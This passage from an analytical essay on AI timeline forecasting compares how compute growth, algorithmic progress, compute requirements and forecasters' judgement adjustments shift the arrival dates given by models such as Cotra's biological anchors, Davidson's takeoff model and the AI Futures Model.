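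Even if algorithms improve only 1.6-fold a year, total growth is well above what Cotra assumed. If physical compute grows fivefold a year, the two together give eightfold annual growth, which covers six orders of magnitude in 6.6 years. With Ho's tenfold figure for algorithms, total growth is 50-fold a year, and the same increase takes 3.5 years.

### What a disagreement is worth in years

Faster growth makes disagreements about the requirement matter less, as in this case of two forecasters who differ by three orders of magnitude:

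| Yearly growth | Orders of magnitude a year | Three orders of magnitude take |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.40 | 7.5 years |
| 3.6-fold | 0.56 | 5.4 years |
| 10.7-fold | 1.03 | 2.9 years |
| 15-fold | 1.18 | 2.6 years |

At the growth rate Cotra expected in 2020, needing 10^35 FLOP rather than 10^32 would delay AI's arrival by most of a decade. At recent growth rates, the delay would be less than three years, provided that growth continues until compute reaches 10^35 FLOP.

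### When growth slows

Compute growth may slow before the missing compute is supplied. Suppose that six orders of magnitude are missing and developers gain one a year, so that supplying them all takes six years. If growth falls to 0.4 orders of magnitude a year after the fourth year, the last two take five years instead of two, and the total is nine. Growth of 0.4 orders of magnitude is a 2.5-fold increase each year, so this scenario returns to Cotra's and Davidson's assumptions after four years of faster growth.

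The delay depends on how much compute is missing when growth slows. This slowdown doesn't change the arrival date for a forecaster who thinks three orders of magnitude are missing, but it adds 7.5 years for one who thinks nine are. Their dates are six years apart if growth stays at one order of magnitude a year and 13.5 years apart if it slows, so the compute requirement regains much of the importance it lost.

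All five models include some kind of slowdown, but at very different times:

| Model | What slows growth | When |
|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | spending settles into slow growth, up to 1% of GDP | from 2025, with the limit around 2050 |
| Biological anchors | algorithms can improve by only two to five orders of magnitude | 2040 to the early 2050s, depending on the anchor |
| Direct Approach | a training run can cost only 0.014–1.5% of world output | about 2028 to 2032 |
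| Full Takeoff Model | the largest run can use only 10% of the world's chips | about 2029 |
| GATE | rapid expansion raises chip prices, and software has a ceiling | from the start |
| AI Futures Model | projected growth in chips and staff slows | along a path the modellers set |

Forecasters who correct Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress also need to change her limits on total progress. Her medium-horizon anchor allows three orders of magnitude of progress from 2020, and algorithms improving threefold a year would reach that limit during 2026. A forecaster who corrected only the rate would predict that algorithms stop improving almost immediately.

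Epoch AI applies the limit on spending in the Direct Approach with the formula

investment = limit × (1 − e^(−trend ÷ limit))

While the trend is far below the limit, investment follows it almost exactly. When the trend reaches the limit, investment is 63% of the limit, and it soon grows no faster than the world economy. The table's dates assume that spending triples every year from the model's $61 million in 2023.

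In the online version of Davidson's model, physical compute grows about 1.9-fold a year until the largest run uses a tenth of the world's chips, then about 1.25-fold a year. By then, AI may be speeding up research enough to partly offset the slowdown.

### Money, chips, power and building time

Money looks like an early constraint on compute growth. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, a yearly rate of about $40 billion. If that spending grew fourfold each year, it would reach $640 billion in 2028 and $2.6 trillion in 2029, when one company would be spending over 2% of world output. Revenue could rise as fast, but only if AI were already doing a large amount of the economy's work.

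The supply of chips is growing more slowly than the leading companies' demand for them. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The leading companies can grow faster than that only by taking a larger share. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Epoch AI expects OpenAI and Anthropic to increase their capacity about fourfold in 2026. If the three companies' capacity kept growing fourfold a year while the world's grew 2.5-fold, their share would rise from 25% in 2025 to 40% in 2026, 64% in 2027 and 100% in 2028.

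Training runs can't keep getting longer either. A developer who spends too long on one run is stuck with old chips and algorithms while a rival who starts later uses better ones. Epoch AI expects this to cap runs at about nine months, probably around 2027. Once runs stop getting longer, fivefold growth in training compute falls to about 3.6-fold.

The 2025 rerun of Davidson's model estimates that power would limit a training run to about 10^29 FLOP, chip production and data to about 10^30, and communication speed inside data centres to about 10^31. Most of these limits matter only after 2030 in the rerun, which assumes that growth slows earlier for financial reasons. If runs instead keep growing fivefold a year from Grok 4, they reach the power limit around the end of 2028. Epoch AI thinks current trends can continue through 2030, which would mean a run of roughly 10^30 FLOP, about ten times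 the rerun's power limit. Companies may partly avoid the power limit by spreading a run over several sites.

Compute supply is easier to predict for the next two years than for the years after, because a gigawatt data centre takes about 2.1 years to build and companies have already started on most of the large sites that will be open in 2028. A shortage of compute is therefore unlikely to affect forecasts for 2027. In forecasts with a larger compute requirement, such as GATE's default, most of the missing compute has yet to be supplied when limits on supply take effect.

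How long a slowdown in physical compute delays arrival depends on algorithms. If physical compute slows to 2.5-fold growth a year, in line with chip supply, but algorithms still improve threefold a year, effective compute grows 0.88 orders of magnitude a year. In the example, the last two orders of magnitude then take 2.3 years instead of five, and the total time to arrival is 6.3 years instead of nine. The three-year delay occurs only if algorithms stall as well, which is more likely if much of their progress has depended on larger and larger training runs.

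## Which inputs move the date most

A forecaster can test an input by changing it, holding the rest of the model fixed, and seeing how far the date moves. When outside forecasters put their own numbers into the two threshold models, slower growth in spending had the largest effect. In Davidson's model, a lower compute requirement moved the date further than faster growth did. The effect of any one input depends heavily on the values of the others.

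### Tournament forecasts in two models

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 experts on catastrophic risks. A few questions concerned the price of computing, the cost of the largest training run and the efficiency of image classifiers. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar turned the superforecasters' median answers into inputs for Cotra's model. The tournament didn't ask about the compute requirement, so Hadshar kept Cotra's.

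| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Effect on effective compute in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 | 1.5 orders of magnitude less |
| Time for spending to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 2.1 less |
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025 | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 | 0.7 less |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.2 less |
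| Time for algorithms to halve the requirement | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | up to 1.7 more |

The last column is a simple calculation that starts both sets of inputs in 2025, uses 2.5 years for Cotra's algorithms and ignores the model's ceilings. Its results match Hadshar's finding that spending growth made the most difference, followed by the price of compute.

The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra only about algorithms, and her ceilings on algorithmic progress remove most of the effect of that difference. In the medium-horizon anchor, progress reaches the ceiling around 2045 if the compute requirement halves every 2.5 years and around 2036 if it halves every 1.6 years, so both rates give the same requirement by 2050.

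| Inputs to Cotra's model | Affordable by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 8% | 46% | 78% | about 2050 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
| Superforecasters, most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| Superforecasters, most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

The aggressive and conservative rows are roughly a 90% confidence interval for the group's median. The experts' inputs gave similar results, except that the most aggressive ones gave a 51% chance by 2050.

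The spending forecasts differed because Cotra estimated how much a company would pay for a transformative model and worked backwards to a growth rate, while many of the tournament's forecasters multiplied the current cost of a training run by a modest factor. According to team summaries that Hadshar quotes, some thought costs had been stuck at around $10 million for years, and one team expected GPT-4 not to be much larger than Chinchilla. GPT-4's training used at least 30 times as much compute as Chinchilla's.

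By 2023 the largest training run had already cost more than the $35 million that the superforecasters expected for the end of 2024. Their inputs proved less accurate than the ones they replaced, so the 2090 median is mainly useful for showing how much the spending assumption matters.

Hadshar also put the tournament's answers into the Direct Approach, again leaving the requirement alone:

| Input or result | Epoch AI | Superforecasters | Experts |
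|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in spending | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Algorithmic progress, orders of magnitude a year | 0.21–0.65 | 0.09–0.20 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Cost of the largest run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Median date | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Chance by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| Chance by 2100 | 80% | 66% | 74% |

Spending growth again had the largest effect, with algorithmic progress close behind. (Hadshar gives Epoch AI's range for algorithms as 0.35–0.75 in another table, so the exact size of that difference is unclear.)

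The superforecasters' forecast of algorithmic progress moved Cotra's model toward earlier dates and Epoch AI's toward later ones. They expected the compute needed for a given level of performance to halve every 1.6 years. That is 0.19 orders of magnitude a year, which is faster than Cotra's rate and slower than all of Epoch AI's range. The tournament asked only about image classifiers, the kind of evidence Cotra started from, while Epoch AI also had data on language models.

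In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters themselves gave a median chance of 3.75% that world output would grow more than 15% in some year before 2070, the survey's definition of transformative AI. With their inputs, Cotra's model gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, and the Direct Approach gives 53%. The definitions differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most of the superforecasters would have rejected parts of both models other than these inputs.

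### Two changes to Davidson's model

In 2025 John Crox reran Davidson's model with two changes. He brought its growth rates into line with Epoch AI's measurements, and he lowered the compute requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP to match what AI could already do in 2024. He also ran the model with each change alone:

| Compute requirement | Davidson's growth rates | Measured growth rates |
|---|---|---|
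| 10^36 FLOP | 2040 | late 2034 |
| 2 × 10^32 FLOP | 2032 | late 2028 |

Measured growth alone brings the date forward by about five years, and the lower requirement alone by eight. Together they bring it forward by about 11 years rather than 13, because each missing order of magnitude takes less time to close when compute grows faster. Crox attributes about half of the change to faster growth. That is fair if growth is changed first, but if the requirement is lowered first, faster growth saves only about three years. Averaging the two orders attributes about four years to growth and seven to the requirement.

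The compute requirement still matters a lot at the faster growth rates, probably because the largest training run reaches its cap on chips sooner, and developers then cover the remaining orders of magnitude slowly.

To produce the faster growth, Crox kept Davidson's assumption that each doubling of research input gives 1.25 doublings of software efficiency, and made research input grow 2.4-fold a year. Efficiency then roughly triples each year (2.4^1.25 ≈ 3), matching the improvement Epoch AI had measured. He could instead have kept Davidson's input growth of about 20% a year and assumed about six doublings of efficiency for each doubling of input. Both choices match past progress, but with the higher return, help from AI researchers would speed up progress far more.

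### The evidence for 2.5%

The lower requirement depends on a guess that companies could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks with the best systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Crox thought anything from 1% to 10% was reasonable and admitted the number was hard to ground in data.

The evidence for it is indirect. In July 2024 METR found that, on software and research tasks, the best models performed about as well as a fairly good researcher given 30 minutes. In November it tested newer models on research engineering problems, where they matched people who worked for about four hours, at roughly a tenth of the cost. When both had more time, people improved much more than the models. Epoch AI interviewed AI researchers, who disagreed about when AI would automate much of their work but expected software engineering to be automated first.

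None of this converts directly into a share of tasks, which Davidson's model weights by what people earn for doing them. As a rough check, Crox estimated that automating 1% of the work of a researcher who earns $500,000 a year would be worth about $400 a month, and he thought researchers would pay at least that much for AI tools.

He then built three scenarios:

| Scenario | Research tasks AI could do in 2024 | Gap between 1% and 100% of tasks | Growth in compute and algorithms | Full automation |
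|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10% | 4.5 orders of magnitude | continues at the recent pace | end of 2026 |
| Central | 2.5% | 6 orders of magnitude | slows modestly | 2028 |
| Conservative | 1% | 8 orders of magnitude | slows sharply | about 2035 |

The commonly quoted date of 2030 is the average of the three scenarios. By early December 2026, nobody was close enough to full automation for the aggressive scenario to come true. Crox described the conservative scenario as one where deep learning stalls, with the data centres for the final training run costing only about $15 billion.

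In these scenarios a wider gap delays full automation, whereas in Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* it brings full automation sooner. The results differ because Crox fixed what AI could do in 2024, while Davidson fixed the compute needed for full automation. Forecasters who report the effect of the gap therefore need to say which end they fixed. A reviewer of Davidson's draft asked him to flag the counterintuitive direction of the effect wherever he compared "aggressive" and "conservative" settings.

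Crox calculated the scenarios in a spreadsheet, outside Davidson's simulation. This let him control each year's growth but removed the feedback from AI to research, which he added by hand near the end. The scenarios' dates are also for the automation of AI research, which comes a year or two before the automation of the rest of the economy in Davidson's model. Crox expected these two simplifications to partly cancel out.

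The timeline model also assumes that the share of automated tasks rises smoothly with effective compute, which may not hold. It may also make training look too affordable. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5 cost about $400 million to train, while OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024. If a training run is only around 5% of a company's compute spending, the cost of the run alone doesn't show whether the company can afford its next model.

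### The modellers' own tests

Davidson's model has the most thorough set of published tests. Epoch AI published 10,000 simulations with a median arrival date of 2043. A tenth of them reach full automation by 2029, and 11% don't reach it before 2100. Epoch AI also published a second set of simulations with lower compute requirements, and a separate ranking of inputs by importance, which it calls "superficial".

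The investment surge after wake-up seems to matter much less than the compute requirement, which moved Davidson's dates by nine years, or the tradeoff between training and runtime compute, which moved them by five. When Crox raised the growth rate of world chip spending after wake-up from 19% to 40% a year, takeoff was only about four months shorter.

Epoch AI didn't publish a comparable analysis in *GATE*. It names the compute requirement and the gap as the main controls on the speed of automation, and encourages users to vary the inputs themselves. The website has presets that set the inputs to their 5th percentile, median or 95th percentile. These presets are hard to interpret as probabilities because, if dozens of inputs are independent, the chance that all of them are at or below their 5th percentile is far less than 5%.

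Benzell and Fradkin's experiments suggest that the requirement matters most in GATE too. *GATE* cites research suggesting that the time needed to move data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP. The model has no setting for such a limit, so changing its inputs can't test the effect. If the limit is 10^28 FLOP and software reaches its ceiling of a 10,000-fold improvement, the largest run would equal 10^32 effective FLOP. Even with the maximum runtime compute, that is enough to automate only about 70% of tasks. With a limit of 10^31 FLOP, full automation would still be possible.

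The AI Futures Project published a basic sensitivity analysis of its model, and the five main sliders on its website control the most influential inputs. One of the strongest determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last. Kwa, who worked on the METR study that measured time horizons, writes in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* that changing this input alone can move the arrival of the first Automated Coder to anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and that there is little data on it.

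The effect is easy to reproduce. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, n doublings take

T × (1 − d^n) ÷ (1 − d)

With a first doubling of four months, the totals are:

| Each doubling takes | 9 doublings | 15 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 20% less time than the last | 17 months | 19 months |
| 10% less time | 25 months | 32 months |
| the same time | 36 months | 60 months |
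| 10% more time | 54 months | 127 months |

Starting from a horizon of four hours, nine doublings reach about one working year and 15 reach about 65 working years. Which of these an Automated Coder needs hardly affects the arrival date if the doublings speed up by 20% each time, but changes it by six years if they slow down by 10%. A test that changes only the required horizon could therefore show almost no effect or a very large one, depending on how the doubling speed changes, which nobody has measured well.

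### Inputs entered as constants

Cotra gave the compute requirement a distribution more than 20 orders of magnitude wide, but used a single forecast for each of the three trends that determine supply. Matthew Barnett objected in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* that her final distribution therefore left out most of the uncertainty about those trends. Marius Hobbhahn later made the same criticism, saying that she used "static singular values rather than distributions that change over time" (quoted in Astral Codex Ten).

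Suppose a model assumes that compute must grow by eight orders of magnitude and that it grows by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, which puts the date 20 years away. If the requirement is uncertain by three orders of magnitude in either direction, the date ranges from 12.5 to 27.5 years away. If growth might also be as fast as one order of magnitude a year, the earliest date is five years away. With growth fixed at 0.4, the model makes any date less than 12 years away look almost impossible, and varying the requirement within its range would not reveal the mistake.

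The effect of an error in a growth rate also gets larger over time. Underestimating growth by 0.1 orders of magnitude a year makes a compute forecast too low by a factor of ten after ten years and about 300 after 25, whereas a starting estimate that is ten times too low makes the forecast ten times too low throughout. An uncertain growth rate should therefore widen the distribution most for distant dates, where Cotra's model put the most probability.

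Adding this uncertainty makes both early and late dates more likely. Barnett concluded that the corrected forecast would be later, mainly because he expected the price of computing to halve only every three to four years, or more slowly. A commenter replied that a wider distribution should raise the probability of transformative AI by 2030, and that specialised chips might improve faster than computing in general. The commenter was right about AI chips, whose price for a given performance now halves about every 1.7 years.

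Hobbhahn adjusted Cotra's model by assuming that algorithmic progress halves the compute requirement every 1.3 to 1.6 years, that a transformative model could run on about a third of the brain's computation instead of ten times the brain's, and that the genome and evolution anchors deserve very little weight. His median was 2036 instead of 2052, and his 10th percentile was about 2025 instead of 2032. He had two more years of data than Cotra. He also changed several assumptions at once, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

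A model that replaces constants with distributions still understates the uncertainty in its arrival date if the distributions are too narrow. Davidson ran 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs, and fewer than a tenth reached full automation by late 2028, the date the model gives with Crox's two corrections.

### Testing the post-mortem

In his 2026 post-mortem, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten argued that Cotra's date was wrong mainly because she greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. He thought that correcting this alone would have brought her forecast very close to current ones. He also revisited a criticism by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, who had called the whole model a wrapper for the assumption that Moore's law would continue. Alexander concluded more broadly that a complicated model can depend on one or two parameters.

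The simplified version of Cotra's model, which uses only the medium-horizon anchor and gives 2045, can be used to check both claims. In the table, the algorithm correction sets algorithmic improvement to threefold a year from 2020, and the physical compute correction sets growth in the largest training run to fivefold a year from 2025. The second column keeps Cotra's limit of three orders of magnitude on algorithmic progress.

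| Correction | Date with the limit | Date without the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2045 | 2045 |
| Algorithms only | 2045 | 2033 |
| Physical compute only | 2034 | 2034 |
| Both | 2032 | 2030 |

Alexander's claim holds only if the limit on algorithmic progress is removed too, because otherwise the date doesn't move at all. Changing only the rate of algorithmic progress would have made it look like one of the least important inputs, even though Cotra's largest error was in that input. The full model has a different limit for each anchor, so the effect there would probably be small rather than zero. This may be why Hadshar found that slowing the superforecasters' algorithmic progress, to allow for the difficulty of transformative tasks, hardly changed the output.

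The table also suggests that algorithms weren't the only important input. Correcting physical compute alone gives 2034, almost as early as correcting algorithms without a limit. A forecaster checking her model in 2025 would have found a large error in algorithms but almost none in compute, because her spending forecast went wrong only after that year. Fivefold growth may not last until the 2030s, so the dates that depend on it are probably somewhat early.

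Nostalgebraist was right that Cotra's original model depends heavily on Moore's law. If the price of compute stopped falling in 2025, algorithms would reach their limit in 2045 and spending would reach its limit around 2050, with six doublings still needed. Spending would then grow only as fast as the economy, and the date would move well past 2100. With both corrections and no limit on algorithms, the same halt delays the date by less than a year, because cheaper chips then supply only about 15% of the yearly growth. Alexander never quite understood the objection and thought that Moore's law hadn't mattered much in the end. Both can be right, because the importance of chip prices depends on how fast the other inputs grow.

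The post-mortem is less reliable on Davidson's model. It says that Crox recalculated the model with Epoch AI's numbers and got 2030, which suggests that the growth rates caused the whole change. But the growth rates alone give late 2034, and the rest of the change comes from the lower compute requirement. In the simplified version of Cotra's model, growth corrections alone give 2030. Much of the difference between the two models comes from Davidson's requirement of 10^36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, which is equivalent to about 10^37 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, or around 300 times the medium-horizon anchor.

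The choice of anchor still matters, because the medians of the short- and long-horizon anchors are five orders of magnitude apart. Crossing that gap takes about 14 years at the growth rate in the simplified version and a little over four at the measured rate. Alexander also wrote that the choice hardly matters, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out and the forecast has to cross about 12 orders of magnitude anyway.

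*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects to the argument that extreme estimates cancel out. If a method produces an estimate based mostly on nematode nervous systems, the essay argues, readers should trust its other estimates less, even when the extremes balance. The essay also explains that a chain of rough guesses can work when the errors partly cancel. For example, if five guesses are each wrong by about a factor of two in random directions, their product is off by a factor of about 4.6. But Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress between 2020 and 2025 was off by a factor of 60, which was too large for smaller errors elsewhere to offset.

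The essay also attributes part of the error to reasoning models, which improved quickly without the hundredfold increase in training compute that had separated earlier generations of GPT. In the comments, one reader defended Cotra, arguing that running a model for longer soon costs more than hiring a person, so developers can't keep scaling run time the way they scaled training. Cotra's model has no input for reasoning at run time, so a sensitivity analysis of its existing inputs could not have tested either view.

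## Judgement added on top of the models' output

Forecasters often publish a different date from the one the model computes. Some judgement goes into the inputs, such as Cotra's anchor weights and the slowdown factor that Epoch AI polled its staff on. Forecasters made the changes below after seeing a model's result.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Model's output | Published | Main reason for the change |
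|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | transformative model | 2052 | 2050 | rounding |
| Cotra, 2022 | transformative AI | 2052, from 2020 | 2040 | a lower bar and new evidence |
| Barnett, 2023 | compute requirement | about 10^35 FLOP | about 10^32 FLOP | the model gives an upper bound |
| Lifland, April 2025 | superhuman coder | December 2028 | 2030 | unknown errors |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2030 | mid-2032 | unknown errors and scarce data |
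| Kokotajlo, December 2025 | Automated Coder | 2029 | 2030 | caution |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated Coder | December 2027 | November 2027 | progress measured against *AI 2027* |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder by January 2030 | 70% | 60% | the model seemed overconfident |

A forecaster who changes a model's arrival date may be correcting a known bias, adding evidence that the model leaves out, allowing for undiscovered mistakes, or forecasting something different from what the model forecasts. A known bias can justify a specific change because forecasters know its direction and sometimes its size, but undiscovered mistakes mostly justify a wider range of dates.

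### Cotra's ten-year revision

In 2020 Cotra's own view was close to her model's. The model gave an 18% chance by 2036, according to *Red Teaming Holden Karnofsky’s AI Timelines*, and she gave about 15%. Two years later she published new personal probabilities:

| Probability of transformative AI | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2032 | about 2026 |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2040 |
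| 60% | about 2064 | 2050 |

Cotra's probability of transformative AI by 2036 rose from 15% in 2020 to 35% in 2022. She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, and the first was a lower bar for what counts as transformative. In 2020 she had pictured AI that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought AI that did most of the work in machine-learning research and engineering would be enough, because it would soon help build AI that could do the rest. If the field needed ten more years to build an AI scientist, AI that made its research ten times faster would cut that to one year.

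This lower bar also made short training horizons more plausible. Cotra had expected a transformative model to need practice at learning unfamiliar skills, with each practice episode lasting as long as a person would take to learn the skill. She had seen little sign that the compute needed for such training was falling, but a coding model could speed up AI research without it. She therefore put significant weight on a horizon of about one second, like a language model's, compared with an average of 32 seconds in her short-horizon anchor. A one-second horizon makes the compute requirement about 32 times smaller. At the growth rate in the simplified version of her model, this brings the arrival date forward by about four years for a forecaster who relies on that anchor.

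Cotra also corrected a plain error in her estimate of how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. The estimate was too low by a factor of nearly ten, equivalent to about 2.7 years of growth at the same rate. The correction made her forecast of the largest training run in 2025 less accurate, raising it from 4 × 10^26 to almost 4 × 10^27 FLOP, about eight times what xAI used for Grok 4. The original forecast was about right presumably because she had also overestimated what a developer would spend on one run, and the two errors cancelled.

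She also expected an earlier date because investment and partial automation would speed up research (an effect Davidson was then studying), deep learning had kept improving with scale, and scores on some benchmarks had risen faster than forecasters predicted.

Cotra found weaker reasons for a later date. Companies had been slower than she expected to build valuable products from language models. DeepMind's Chinchilla results also implied that training data should grow in proportion to a network's size, N, whereas she had assumed N^0.8. Scaling from GPT-3's 10^11 parameters to her 10^15 would therefore take about six times as much data as she had assumed, which adds two years. One reader of her update found it odd that a discovery about more efficient training should delay the forecast. Another explained that the effect depends on what the forecaster holds fixed. If the network must be the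 size of a brain, training it well takes more data than Cotra had thought. The Direct Approach instead requires only that the network reach a certain loss, which Chinchilla's training method does with less compute.

Cotra didn't say how many years each reason contributed, and the reasons overlap too much to add up. Her new median matched the most aggressive of the three she gave in 2020, when her conservative one was 2090. Her judgement moved the date in the right direction, but her reasons didn't include what Astral Codex Ten later identified as her main mistake, which was assuming that algorithms were improving much more slowly than they already were.

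Probabilities set by hand can also be inconsistent in ways that a simulation would rule out. Cotra's imply a 2.5% chance of arrival per year until 2026, about half that for the next four years, and more than 3% per year in the 2030s. Readers could see no reason for the dip, and they also questioned the fall to 1% per year after 2040. Cotra defended the later fall because spending on training can't keep growing quickly once the largest runs cost tens of billions of dollars, but she expected further thought to shift her numbers.

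### Correcting a bound

Barnett had the clearest reason to change a model's output, because the Direct Approach estimates an upper bound. One reader of his 2023 essay took the most likely requirement on its chart to be about 10^35 FLOP, ten orders of magnitude above GPT-4, and objected that Barnett was treating a bound as a prediction. Barnett replied that his own distribution centred on 10^32 FLOP. At the growth rate that older models assumed, this lower requirement brings the arrival date forward by about five years.

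He then moved the date later, by more than the correction for the bound had moved it earlier. He thought transformative AI would probably arrive within 15 years, or by about 2038, if there were no substantial delays. He had added about four years to what compute alone suggested because robots were still unimpressive. After allowing for regulation, other delays and the chance that his model was wrong, he put his overall median 20 to 30 years away, between 2043 and 2053.

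Barnett first gave transformative AI a 2% chance of arriving before 2030. A reader pointed out that a version of Davidson's model with a median requirement of 10^31 FLOP gave 28%. The reader also argued that doubts about a model should raise a probability as low as 2%, since most ways the model could be wrong would make the event more likely. Barnett raised his figure to 5% and later to 18%. He attributed most of the change to the sliders he had used to draw the distribution, which couldn't produce the shape he wanted, so even his published probabilities only roughly matched what he believed.

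### Evidence the model leaves out

In August 2026 Kokotajlo made only small changes to the AI Futures Model's forecast. He became slightly more confident because the three ways of setting the requirement agreed, and he moved the Automated Coder's arrival one month earlier to reflect how closely events were following the *AI 2027* scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo had calculated that if events continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. By August Kokotajlo preferred a pace of 75%, which gives an Automated Coder in mid-2027, compared with early 2028 at 60%.

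The pace depends on which measures the forecasters include. Their largest miss was on a survey measure of how much the public cared about AI, and they wondered whether they should have chosen a different measure. A reader trusted the survey over the forecasters' impressions because they talk mostly to people who already follow AI. One of the forecasters conceded that this was reasonable for anyone without other evidence. The measure probably belongs in a separate test, because public attention is a poor measure of how fast AI is improving. But dropping it after it went against the scenario would have made the scenario look more accurate.

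Halstead considered evidence for both earlier and later arrival dates. In early results from an unpublished evaluation, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, and companies' spending plans had grown since the group last updated its compute projections. But he thought unreliable reasoning or poor alignment might hold back automated coding even as technical skill improved. He made these adjustments without a formula, so readers can check the evidence but not the weight he gave it.

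### Allowing for mistakes nobody has found

Lifland delays the model's dates mainly because he expects it to contain errors he hasn't noticed. He first did this with the models behind *AI 2027*, when he moved the median for a superhuman coder from December 2028 to 2030. (The January 2027 date mentioned earlier came from a single run with median settings.) In December 2025 he moved the new model's date for Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032 and its 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. He also thought developers might run short of data where they couldn't rely on AI-generated data, a limit the model doesn't include. In August he made a smaller allowance for unknown errors because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly.

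He raised the chance of superintelligence within three years of the Automated Coder from 43% to 60%, because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and manufacturing chips.

Halstead made a similar correction by changing the simulated runs. He capped the gap between an Automated Coder and TED-AI in each run at two years, five years, ten years or not at all, chosen at random. An eight-year gap therefore stays the same half the time and otherwise shrinks to two or five years. He also gave each run a 25% chance of a six-month minimum gap, in case some steps can't be hurried. He lowered the model's probability that an Automated Coder arrives by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

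Both forecasters shifted probability toward later dates. Lifland had some reason to, since the mistakes the group found in its older model had made the dates too early. But an unknown mistake can also make a model's dates too late. In December 2025 Kokotajlo delayed his median by a year and widened his range in both directions, giving a 9% chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no artificial general intelligence by 2050.

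### Changing the question

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project changed the conditions attached to its forecasts. All three forecasters now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. Their earlier documents had implied that they allowed for such slowdowns, but they had hardly considered the possibility, and some had already been assuming there would be none. The change therefore probably had little effect on their dates.

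Whether a forecast allows for slowdowns affects how to read it. A reader of Cotra's 2022 update warned that if regulation delayed AI by 20 years, every forecast that assumed no slowdown would look bad, because it had left out one of the biggest influences on the date. Governments already restrict nuclear power and human cloning, and a few expensive chip factories are easy to control. Another reader doubted that politicians would act in time. The AI Futures Project thinks a forecast without slowdowns is more informative than one that mixes in guesses about policy. That is reasonable for anyone deciding whether to slow AI down, because they need to know what happens otherwise. But the group's 2027 date then can't be compared directly with Barnett's 2043–2053, which allows for slowdowns, and if companies do slow down, nobody will be able to score the 2027 forecast properly.

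### Whether judgement confirms what forecasters already believed

A model's output may need adjusting because every model leaves things out, and ignoring a known omission would be a mistake. Before trusting a detailed model, the AI Futures Project recommends asking simpler questions, such as whether AI that can do nearly everything is possible at all. It also thinks extrapolating trends has a better record than intuition alone, which is a reason to keep adjustments small.

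Forecasters risk adjusting their estimates until the answer feels right. The blogger titotal criticised the group's 2025 model for using a guess about when AI would master a benchmark, even though the group had fitted a curve that gave a date. Lifland defended making intuitive changes to quantitative results. In August 2026, the forecasters acknowledged that they might have chosen inputs that confirmed their views. They had tried to set their inputs before looking at the results, but Lifland had seen the simple uplift rule's results before setting his inputs for it.

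The same model also did little to settle the disagreements between Kokotajlo and Lifland. A reader noticed that their forecasts for TED-AI hadn't converged, which Lifland found somewhat concerning. The forecasts came much closer only in November, after METR's report.

Social pressure can push a forecast in either direction. Cotra thought she might be updating too slowly, because a large change would make her earlier forecast look unreasonable. But she may also have been drawn toward earlier dates, because most of her friends expected AI soon and she rarely imagined in detail a world where progress was slow. Mowshowitz similarly agreed with the direction of the November revisions, but thought many forecasters were catching up with evidence from the AI companies that they should have accepted months earlier.

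### The record so far

No one has built an Automated Coder, so none of these forecasts can be fully judged yet. The evidence up to late 2026 has favoured changes that made dates earlier. Cotra's ten-year revision now looks too small. Barnett's lower requirement is close to the one in the 2025 rerun of Davidson's model, but the long delays Barnett added look less convincing.

In December 2025, the new model's later dates seemed to support Lifland's decision to move his forecast from December 2028 to 2030. Eleven months later, he expected a harder milestone, a Superhuman AI Researcher, in 2027, which was earlier than the date he had abandoned. Kokotajlo's intuition in December 2025 was that events were only a year or two behind *AI 2027*. He mostly deferred to the model's later dates and added another year, but the view he came to hold was closer to his original intuition.

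The speedup that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's findings in November was far larger than their model had led them to expect. The model's forecast had been too slow, and both allowances for unknown errors had moved its dates even later. If AI caused less of Anthropic's acceleration than METR estimated, as Tadepalli argues, those allowances may still prove partly right.

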